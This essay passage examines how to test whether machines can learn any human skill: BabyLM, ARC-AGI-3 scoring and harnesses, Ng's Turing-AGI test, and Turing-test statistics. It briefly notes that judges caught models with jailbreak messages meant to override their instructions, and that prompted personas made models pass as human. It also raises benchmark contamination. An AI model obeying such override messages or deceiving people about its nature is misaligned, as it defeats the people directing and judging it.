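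Chollet wants general AI to start from knowledge similar to what humans start with, and he based his ARC puzzle tests, the latest of which is ARC-AGI-3, on that principle. It is close to the same-total reading. But Chollet measures intelligence by degree, while a machine either meets UltraSane's definition or doesn't. A machine that learned every human skill very inefficiently would satisfy "could learn" on the same-lessons reading and still get a very low score from Chollet. His measure is also hard to use directly, since no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

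### Training on a child's worth of words

The obvious experiment for the same-lifetime reading is to give a machine the inputs a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has done this for words since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for the fourth round. Entrants may train a model on up to 100 million words in the "strict" track and 10 million in "strict-small". A new track allows 100 million tokens of mixed English, Dutch and Chinese.

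A model may go through its training text at most about ten times. The organisers introduced that limit in 2025, after seeing models improve with many more passes than any child gets. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they have not limited computing power. By some estimates, a child's brain does more computation than the entries do anyway.

The word limit matches a child's exposure, but only some of the text is what a child would hear or read. In the organisers' 100-million-word collection, 28.4 million words are speech to children. Most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles, adult conversation and Simple English Wikipedia. Entrants can also substitute other text.

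The most recent results are from 2025, when the challenge received 32 models. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) scored them on language tasks and on similarity to people, such as whether human readers spent longer on the words a model rated improbable. In the strict track, the best new model averaged 39.0 over the two kinds of score, below the 43.5 of the previous year's winning design, which the organisers retrained for comparison. In strict-small, two new models scored 42.3, against 37.4 for the best older design. AMLM-Hard-Decay, the strict-small winner on language tasks, trains by guessing hidden words and concentrates on those that are hardest for it to guess.

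Models can learn grammar from this much data. One test measures whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Some of the models did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They did worse than both Llama and people on harder tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

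The organisers considered testing the models on the harder tasks by prompting alone, with no extra training for each task, but dropped the idea because the ability to learn from a prompt doesn't emerge reliably from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the internal machinery for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the strict budget. A large model uses the same ability to pick up a notation from one example. With current methods, then, a language model meets the same-lessons condition because it has trained on too much text to meet the same-lifetime condition.

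Children get more than text. They see what people are talking about, and people answer them. To test both kinds of input, BabyLM let models train on captioned pictures in one track and learn from a larger model's feedback in another. Gul and colleagues report that no picture entry beat the organisers' own models, and that no entry taught by a larger model beat those in the strict track. Both tracks had few entrants, and the ready-made image data may have held the picture models back, so this is weak evidence that sight and conversation don't help. Putting the texts in a helpful order, as a school might, has been entrants' most popular idea, but it has seldom won.

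### Learning from a camera on a child's head

Other researchers have used video recorded from children's point of view. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses BabyView, the largest collection of everyday video from cameras worn by infants. BabyView contains 493 hours of video, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). *EgoBabyVLM* trains one model to match pictures with words and another to produce text about pictures, as baselines for later work. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) uses an older collection, SAYCam, for which three infants wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of roughly 6 and 32 months. *BabyVLM-V2* puts SAYCam's total at 478 hours, though other papers give a lower figure.

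In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from one of the SAYCam children, and it learned to link some words to the objects they name. This result set off much of the work that followed. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used speech-recognition software to transcribe more of the recordings, which gave them seven times as much data and let them repeat the study with all three children. Linking words to objects without a dictionary or a built-in list of things is part of what infants do, but only a small part.

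These models get far less input than a child, who is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years; 61 hours is 0.4% of that. But they also get help that no infant has. They receive the speech as written words, so they don't have to find the words in a stream of sound. *BabyVLM-V2* uses another trained model, X-CLIP, to keep only the clips in which picture and speech match well enough, which brings in knowledge from outside the child's experience. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that earlier models of this kind went through the recordings several times in shuffled order, while a child lives through each day once.

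A model trained on a recording can't choose what to look at, either. The infant chose to turn towards the dog, or to drop the spoon to see what would happen, and the camera recorded the outcome.

### Turing's child machine

Turing faced this difficulty in 1950, in the paper that introduced the imitation game. He thought that programming an adult mind directly would be slow, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and experience other than education. He hoped that the initial state was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

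Turing's plan also has a counterpart to evolution, which is the engineers' search for a good learner rather than pretraining. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, and tries a different design. Turing guessed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. A machine built and taught this way would come close to meeting the same-total condition, while a language model gets most of its ability from the text it reads in pretraining.

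But he saw that the machine could not have exactly the same education as a child. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Even if engineers fixed these problems, the other children at school would make too much fun of it.

Both examples are about inputs. A child who fetches coal learns how heavy a full scuttle is and what happens if you swing it, and a machine can't learn this just by being in the same room. The teasing matters because children get much of their information from other people, and a pupil whom everybody laughs at hears different things from the pupil at the next desk. Taken strictly, "the same inputs" is an impossible condition for anything that acts, even for two sisters, because what a learner does changes what it sees and hears next. An experimenter can at most offer a machine the same opportunities,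 and for many skills those depend on a similar body and on people who treat it much as they would treat a child.

Turing was not very worried about missing senses. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other". But that communication has to carry enough information. If a teacher could only reward and punish, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and would take many blows, one for each "no", before getting it right.

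### People who learn without sight or hearing

Keller's example also bears on how to count the data people learn from. Byrnes roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If the quantity of visual data explained why people learn so much from so few words, people blind from birth should be at a huge disadvantage in general ability. Byrnes and Patel both say that blind people fall behind only where sight is directly relevant. Neither cites a study, but the general point is hard to deny, since blind people become lawyers and mathematicians. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens he allows a hearing person. That is less convincing, because a child in a signing family may see as much language as other children hear.

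This greatly weakens the claim that vision closes the gap between child and model. It doesn't show that a learner could do without a body, because none of the people in these examples learned from text alone. A blind child still handles things, walks into them, and has parents who respond. Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and her teacher spelled words into her hand while she touched what they named.

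For the learning definition, "the same inputs" is better defined skill by skill, as whatever people who learn the skill rely on. It can't mean a full set of human senses, because then a blind lawyer would not have had the inputs for learning law. Law needs language and experience of other people, while matching paint needs colour vision. A machine without eyes that fails to learn paint-matching has neither failed nor passed UltraSane's test, because it never had what a human learner has. Somebody would have to give a machine arms and legs and let it try to fill a coal scuttle to find out whether it could learn to do so.

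## How learning has been tested, and how current systems do

Most AI tests measure a skill once, which doesn't show whether the machine could have learned it. If a machine fills a coal scuttle at its first attempt, its makers may have trained it on coal scuttles for months. To measure learning, a tester has to know how well the machine could already do the task. The tester can test it before and after a lesson, or choose a task so new that the machine can't already be good at it.

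The difference matters for the learning definition because people keep developing new skills, and a machine that started with every current human skill might still be unable to learn a new one.

It also matters where the machine keeps what it has learned. A language model works from its context, the text it is currently given, and loses what it learned there when the session ends. Software can save notes to a file and show them to the model next time, but neither the context nor the notes change the model itself. That requires changing its parameters, which developers mostly do before release. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context. They think a robust system should be able to keep learning and retain what it learns.

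### When practice looks like learning

A test is good evidence of learning only if its questions are unfamiliar to the model. A developer without access to the questions can still train a model on a million similar ones, leaving it very little to learn during the test. Kriuk (2026), in the independently published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that making models and their training data larger has generally had this effect. Kriuk calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", meaning that the systems cover more tasks without being general.

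Chollet's ARC puzzles show how this can happen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different and the official test puzzles are private, so memorising answers doesn't help. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version, describes a way round this. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, most of the private ones will be similar to ones the model has practised.

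The Foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, but this doesn't show how much the material helped, since knowing a digit's colour doesn't by itself solve a puzzle.

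A test of learning therefore has to keep its questions hidden and make them unlike the published examples, so that practising on the examples doesn't prepare a model for the test. General knowledge must also be of little use, or a model that has read most of the internet will start with an advantage.

This is easier to arrange for puzzles than for the skills people care about. To find out whether a model could learn plumbing, a tester would ideally remove every trace of plumbing from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and then give it lessons. That would be extremely expensive for one skill. A cheaper approach is to test the model on something that did not exist when its training ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game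 released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a great deal about the original.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most thorough attempt so far to build a learning test that avoids these problems. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. UltraSane's definition is nearly the same but has no speed requirement.

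The test consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can make at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

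*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) describes the change from the older grid puzzles to games as a move from adapting across tasks to adapting within one. Someone solving a grid puzzle can see all the evidence from the start, but someone playing a game has to press keys to see what happens, then revise their guess.

The designers allow a game to rely only on knowledge that people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and bump into each other, things fall and bounce, shapes have insides and outsides, and some objects pursue goals. They forbid letters, numbers, cultural conventions such as green for "go", and recognisable pictures of things like keys. The experiment with the disguised video game showed that such pictures give adults a large head start.

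Each game also has to be unlike the others. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they apparently exempted the opening levels.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. These are easier than the rest and lack many of their mechanisms. The Foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking, because the Foundation has to send them to a company's servers to test its model.

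### Counting moves

A player's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level,

level score = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of moves the machine made and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed that level. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number, so any level it completes is worth at least about 4%. No level can earn more than 115%.

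Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 moves on every level and a machine completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 moves. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.11.

It has completed three fifths of the levels and gets 11%. The total is the average over all games.

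The squaring is meant to penalise trial and error. The program that won a preview competition in 2025 completed levels without working out much about them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by predicting which moves would change the picture and trying those.

The score counts only moves made in the game. It ignores computation and what the model learned in pretraining, so a machine can think through thousands of possible moves before making one without penalty. In terms of the last section, this test follows the same-lessons reading. It tries to make prior knowledge useless, whereas Chollet's formula subtracts credit for it.

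### How well people do

About ten people tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, of which 135 were kept. The Foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true only in the sense that it selected games that at least two people had solved.

The participants were members of the public, tested at a centre in San Francisco. Each earned over $100 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and an attempt typically lasted about seven minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the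 same records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

Given these figures, two of the earlier readings of "human" set different standards. A machine that must learn whatever *some* human can learn has to solve every game, whereas one that must match a typical adult could fail more than half of them. momom2, a pseudonymous forum commenter, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. This seems right about the slogan, because a reader who sees "100%" will probably imagine an ordinary person winning every time. But it seems too harsh on the test. The learning definition only concerns skills that people can learn, so it makes sense to exclude games that nobody can learn.

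The baseline is also demanding. It leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so on hard levels it reflects only the few people who finished. It was originally stricter, based on the second-best player's performance. The Foundation switched to the median because one player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that was nearly impossible to match. The switch raised scores slightly.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

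Leading models mostly failed at ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the revised scoring. In a six-level game the first level carries 1/21 of the weight, so a system could get about that score by matching people on the first level of one game in ten and failing everything else. Two newer models did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 of their attempts.

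Scores then rose very quickly. These are for the semi-private games, with the Foundation's standard set-up:

| Model | When (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

An article by Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, gives the Opus 5 figure, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the Astra figure. There seems to have been no higher score in the standard set-up since. On 28 October the news site EconoTimes was still reporting Astra's September figure.

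As it played, Astra took notes on where things were and what each control did, in a shorthand it made up along the way. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Taking notes like these looks much more like working out an unfamiliar game than recalling a familiar one. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, so researchers can now compare such notes with what people say.

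### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from a different harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it becomes too long.

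OpenAI had already complained about the plainer setup in July. After each move, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support this finding.

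TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how much the harness affects the score. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness with effort at maximum. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, including one of its own, because the two figures come from different harnesses. The comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

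Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% on Standard with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low reasoning effort. This may have the same cause. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, where the harness preserves it. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference.

Which score fits "the same inputs" depends on how we treat memory. ARC Prize says that people and machines received identical information because both got the same prompt and list of available moves. But a person playing the game also remembers their earlier thoughts, which nobody counts as an extra input. The Standard harness discards the machine's earlier reasoning, except for what it wrote down. A human tester who lost every unwritten thought after each move would probably also do badly, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't learn.

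The adapter only keeps what the model has worked out for itself and adds no information about the games, so it brings the machine's situation closer to the person's. 99.9% is therefore the more relevant figure for the learning definition, which covers artificial systems of any kind. ARC Prize reports both figures and has a good reason for keeping the Standard harness, which allows a fair comparison between companies. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That may be so, but UltraSane's sentence doesn't include that requirement.

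Other harnesses do include help from people. A team at Duke University built one for three of the public games, and the Foundation then tried it on the rest. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. So the harness seems to have contained strategies from its developers that suited some games but not others. The Foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Because scores on these games can reflect strategies or moves supplied by people, the Foundation ignores them when judging progress. Strands Agents has a self-reported score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness.

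Tools are a less clear case. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no computer or notepad. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with any built-in tools and giving the same tools to the humans they are compared with. By that standard, the PRO-LONG results need a new human baseline from people who can program.

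### What a near-perfect score is worth

In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of this advantage doesn't show in the score, which is capped at 115% for each level and 100% in total. The leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even once they could solve the games.

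At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Astra had beaten a test that ARC Prize built around its own definition of AGI. ARC Prize praised the result but declined to call Astra an AGI.

This is consistent, since success at one kind of task removes only one reason to deny that a system is AGI. The games are also a small and unusual sample of human skills. They have fixed rules and a definite end, and a person masters one in minutes, whereas the violin takes years to learn and has no exact point at which the learner has succeeded.

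It is also hard to rule out that Astra had practised on similar games. The Foundation can guard its private games, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. A developer could use the 25 public games to generate thousands more in the same style, much as someone may have done with the earlier puzzles. The private games are deliberately different, which limits how much this would help, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI did it. Better learning, practice on similar games, or both could explain the rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months.

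The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The difference would matter to an employer, but it doesn't affect whether Astra meets UltraSane's definition, which sets no price limit.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 barely measures retention. Its designers made every game unlike the others, so a system that forgot everything between games would score almost as well as one that remembered. Yet GPT-5 scored zero on retention, one of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

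One attempt to carry learning over from session to session used written notes. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents play the public games and write manuals on what they learn for other agents to read. An agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels. According to Agno, the company that published the work, Google's smaller gemini-3.7-flash scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 after reading GPT-5.6's manuals, and needed a third as much output per game.

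So what one model learns can last beyond the session and pass to another model without changes to either model's parameters. But these manuals describe the same games that the second model then played. The result would be more impressive if the manuals helped with a game that neither model had seen. Agno ran the experiment itself and sells software for building agents, although an official scorecard confirms GPT-5.6's total.

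Notes probably help with some skills more than others. They can hold the rules of a game or a company's refund policy. They help much less with playing the violin, because most of that skill is in small adjustments of the hand that nobody can write down. Burnell and colleagues cite research showing that, in people, learning a skill by practice can occur separately from learning facts. If the same is true of machines, manual skills will need lasting changes to the model itself.

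Making such changes repeatedly is called continual learning. Training a neural network on a new task often damages its performance on old ones, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Giving each skill its own copy of the system largely avoids this. A tester can check for forgetting by teaching one skill, then a second, and then testing the first again. Burnell and colleagues would treat a bad result on that final test as a failure of memory, unless the system never learned the first skill properly, which they would call a failure of learning.

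Continual learning is also different from learning quickly, because a system could keep everything it was taught and still need ten thousand lessons for each new thing.

### The Turing-AGI Test

All the tests so far use games and puzzles because they are easy to keep secret. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes to get the same secrecy with real work. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, published the idea in January 2026 and calls it the Turing-AGI Test. It works like this:

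1. The candidate is either a machine or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software.
2. A judge designs an experience that lasts several days. The candidate doesn't know in advance what it will be.
3. The candidate goes through a period of training, for instance as a call-centre operator.
4. The candidate then does the job, taking real or simulated calls, and gets feedback along the way.
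5. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Unlike Turing's game, Ng's test does not require the machine to pretend to be anyone. He argues that most developers want to build systems that do useful work, not systems that fool judges. He also objects to fixed sets of questions because developers end up tuning their models to them, even if only indirectly. That is much harder to do when the judge can invent any job.

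Of the tests considered here, this one comes closest to testing the learning definition directly, because both candidates get the same lessons. It still has the usual weakness that prior knowledge can look like learning. A model that has read thousands of call-centre scripts may do well on the first morning, before any training. To find out whether it can learn, the judge should also test it before the training, or teach something nobody could have read about, such as support for an invented product with unusual rules.

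A single pass would also prove little about "any skill". If a machine passes all n experiences that judges have drawn at random from all possible ones, then at 95% confidence its true pass rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n), which is 5% after one pass, 86% after twenty and 97% after a hundred. At three days each, a hundred experiences would take 300 days. Software can run them in parallel, but this would require many human candidates and judges. The experiences would also all be remote work, so they would not test skills such as plumbing or playing the violin.

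Ng wrote about running a competition as a possibility, and there seems to be no published result from one. He would welcome a round in which every machine failed, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI are misleading students and business leaders and could feed an investment bubble.

### A robot at university

Goertzel's robot college student test, one of the four procedures that MIRI lists, has almost the opposite strengths to Ng's test. A degree takes years rather than days, so it checks retention without a separate exam. A student who forgets first-year calculus will have trouble with third-year physics. The robot also has to learn much that nobody sets out to teach, such as which lecturers expect students to repeat the lecturer's own examples.

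But little about a university course is secret. The syllabus is public, the textbooks are on sale, and students post old exam papers online. A model could have been trained on all of this before enrolling, and might then pass most written exams without attending a lecture. Its degree would show that it has the knowledge, but not that it learned anything at the university. Laboratory work and group projects would be harder to prepare for.

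Combining the two would be better than using either alone. A judge could invent a subject, teach it over a term to people and machines together, and make the later weeks depend on the earlier ones. That would be expensive, and the judge could use each subject only once, because the material would no longer be new after the first class.

### Kinds of learning with few good tests

Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties and say that learning is one of four for which existing tests have large gaps. They list six kinds of learning that an AGI should be capable of. ARC-AGI-3 covers some of them much better than others:

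| Kind of learning | Example | In ARC-AGI-3? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming concepts | Seeing what different leaks have in common | Yes |
| Associating things that occur together | Linking an error message with a power cut | Yes |
| Learning from rewards and punishments | Finding out which replies calm angry callers | Partly; rewards are rare |
| Watching others | Seeing a plumber solder a joint, then doing it | No; nobody demonstrates |
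| Practising | Playing a scale until it is even | Hardly; no physical control, and only one attempt |
| Learning a language | Taking calls in Dutch after a course | No; the games contain no words |

Current models know many languages, but they learned them in pretraining from far more text than any language course contains. Testing whether a model can learn a language requires finding or inventing one that was not in its training data.

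Burnell and colleagues also want a different human baseline from ARC Prize's. They would test a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report what share of them the machine outperforms on each faculty. This would give a figure for how many people can solve a task, instead of establishing only that humans can. The researchers are working with academics on hidden tests to fill the gaps.

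Watching and practising are the two kinds of learning that matter most for plumbing and the violin, and a game on a grid can't test either. Both would come up naturally over the two months of keepamovin's experiment. For example, a judge could show the robot once how a stiff gate latch works, then see whether it can open the gate the following week.

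## What it means to be indistinguishable, and for how long

keepamovin's robot passes if it convinces a person that it is human. How hard that is depends on who the person is and what the two of them do together. A stranger who exchanges five lines of text with a machine is easier to convince than a suspicious flatmate. It also matters how good the imitation has to be, because no machine will get exactly the same verdicts as a human from every possible judge.

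So a claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a human is incomplete until it specifies four things:

- **The judge**, who might be a student, an expert on AI or even a piece of software.
- **The channel**, such as typed text, speech or a shared house.
- **The duration** of the contact.
- **The margin**, meaning the largest difference in verdicts that still counts as no difference.

The machine is indistinguishable from a human if judges of that kind, using that channel for that long, do no better than guessing, within the margin, at telling the two apart.

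### Measuring the gap

Let h be the chance that a judge says "human" after meeting a human, and m the chance that a judge says "human" after meeting the machine. The measure is

gap = h − m.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then say which it was. Participants judged real people to be human 67% of the time and GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, a gap of 13 percentage points. They judged ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to be human 22% of the time, a gap of 45 points. In an earlier public version of the test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found rates of 66% for people and 49.7% for the best GPT-4 set-up, a gap of 16 points.

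Jones and Bergen count GPT-4's 54% as a pass, since judges guessing at random would say "human" half the time. But random guessers would also say "human" for half the real people, and these judges said it for 67% of them. If judges meet equal numbers of humans and machines, their share of correct verdicts is one half plus half the gap between the rates at which they judge humans and machines to be human. For GPT-4 that is 56.5%, which is poor but better than guessing.

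A gap of zero doesn't prove that a machine is indistinguishable from a human. Judges who call everybody human also produce one, and so do the jurors Turing worried about, who call everybody a machine to avoid being fooled. An experiment therefore needs to include a machine that is easy to identify, to show that its judges can tell at least some machines from humans. Most of these studies use ELIZA.

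In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine and picks the one they think is human. If the machine gets a share m of the votes, the human gets 1 − m, so the gap between them is 1 − 2m, which is zero when the machine wins half the time.

Published pass marks allow very different margins. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, and many people have since treated fooling 30% of judges as a pass. At that mark, the gap between right and wrong answers is 40 points. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that Turing's figure was a forecast and not the standard he set for the game. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, use the 30% mark. They showed people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a language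 model, and people mistook the artificial one for the real one 39% of the time. That result comfortably passes the 30% mark, but it still leaves a gap of 22 points between right and wrong answers.

### Five minutes of text

The best-known recent result is from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The judge saw two chat windows, one with a human and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was human. The 1,023 games they analysed were short, with a median of eight messages.

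One set of instructions told the machine that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. It also supplied recent news and details the human players would know, such as what the study paid. A second set, the persona prompt, added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games when it had the persona and 36% when it didn't. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the persona and 38% without. ELIZA won 23%, and GPT-4o, which had no persona, won 21%. Jones and Bergen think the persona's effect shows that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would look human.

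In the strict sense, 73% isn't indistinguishability. The gap is −46 points, and reversing every verdict would have made the judges right 73% of the time. They detected a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans but mislabeled it. Jones and Bergen reply that humans differ in this way too, since if two people played against each other, one might regularly seem more human. They add that the human players might have done equally well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. For the robot test, the direction of the gap matters more than its size, because keepamovin only requires the judge to believe that the robot is human.

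Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they used one of two unusual tactics: typing something strange, such as random letters, or trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the machine's instructions. Judges who believed a player was human because it didn't know something also tended to be right.

### The same conversations with other judges

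Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, later tested whether software could identify which conversation in each of 557 of the longer pairs involved a human player. The original human judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right on 89%.

Giving the machine a persona lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 96% to 59% and human judges' accuracy from 69% to 40%. It hardly changed the accuracy of GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in the wording, but GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus identified it every time. The best detectors are newer than the models they identified and may have been trained on similar output, so they might do worse against current models.

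A judge can fail to tell a machine from a person because their answers are alike, or because the answers differ and the judge doesn't notice. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They collected written answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and showed the answers in pairs to more than 3,800 people. They also trained a simple statistical model to classify the answers as human or GPT using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation.

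That model distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. People's sensitivity, on a scale where zero is guessing, fell much further. It dropped from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick out the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pairs. So punctuation and typing errors still distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's, and the main change was that human readers were less able to tell them apart.

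keepamovin's test specifies "a person", which presumably rules out running the robot's conversation through a detector every evening. An experimenter would have to make that explicit, because a judge with GPTZero on a laptop would probably catch a robot that the same judge would otherwise accept.

### Too few judges to show equivalence

In many studies, a machine passes if judges do not do significantly better than chance at telling it from a human. This can happen because the machine imitates humans very well or because the study had too few judges to detect a poor imitation.

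*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, run in Finnish in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen expected judges to identify the machine, because models train on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. Each judge sent at least three questions to a human and the machine, then made a final choice. Of 36 judges, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because they said they were uncertain.

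Their score is right minus wrong, divided by the total, which is the same as the gap: (17 − 16) ÷ 36 = 0.03. To see how precise that is, give each judge 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for undecided. The standard deviation of these numbers is 0.97, so the standard error of the average is 0.97 ÷ √36 = 0.16. With 36 judges, the 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors on either side:

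0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16, or about −0.30 to 0.36.

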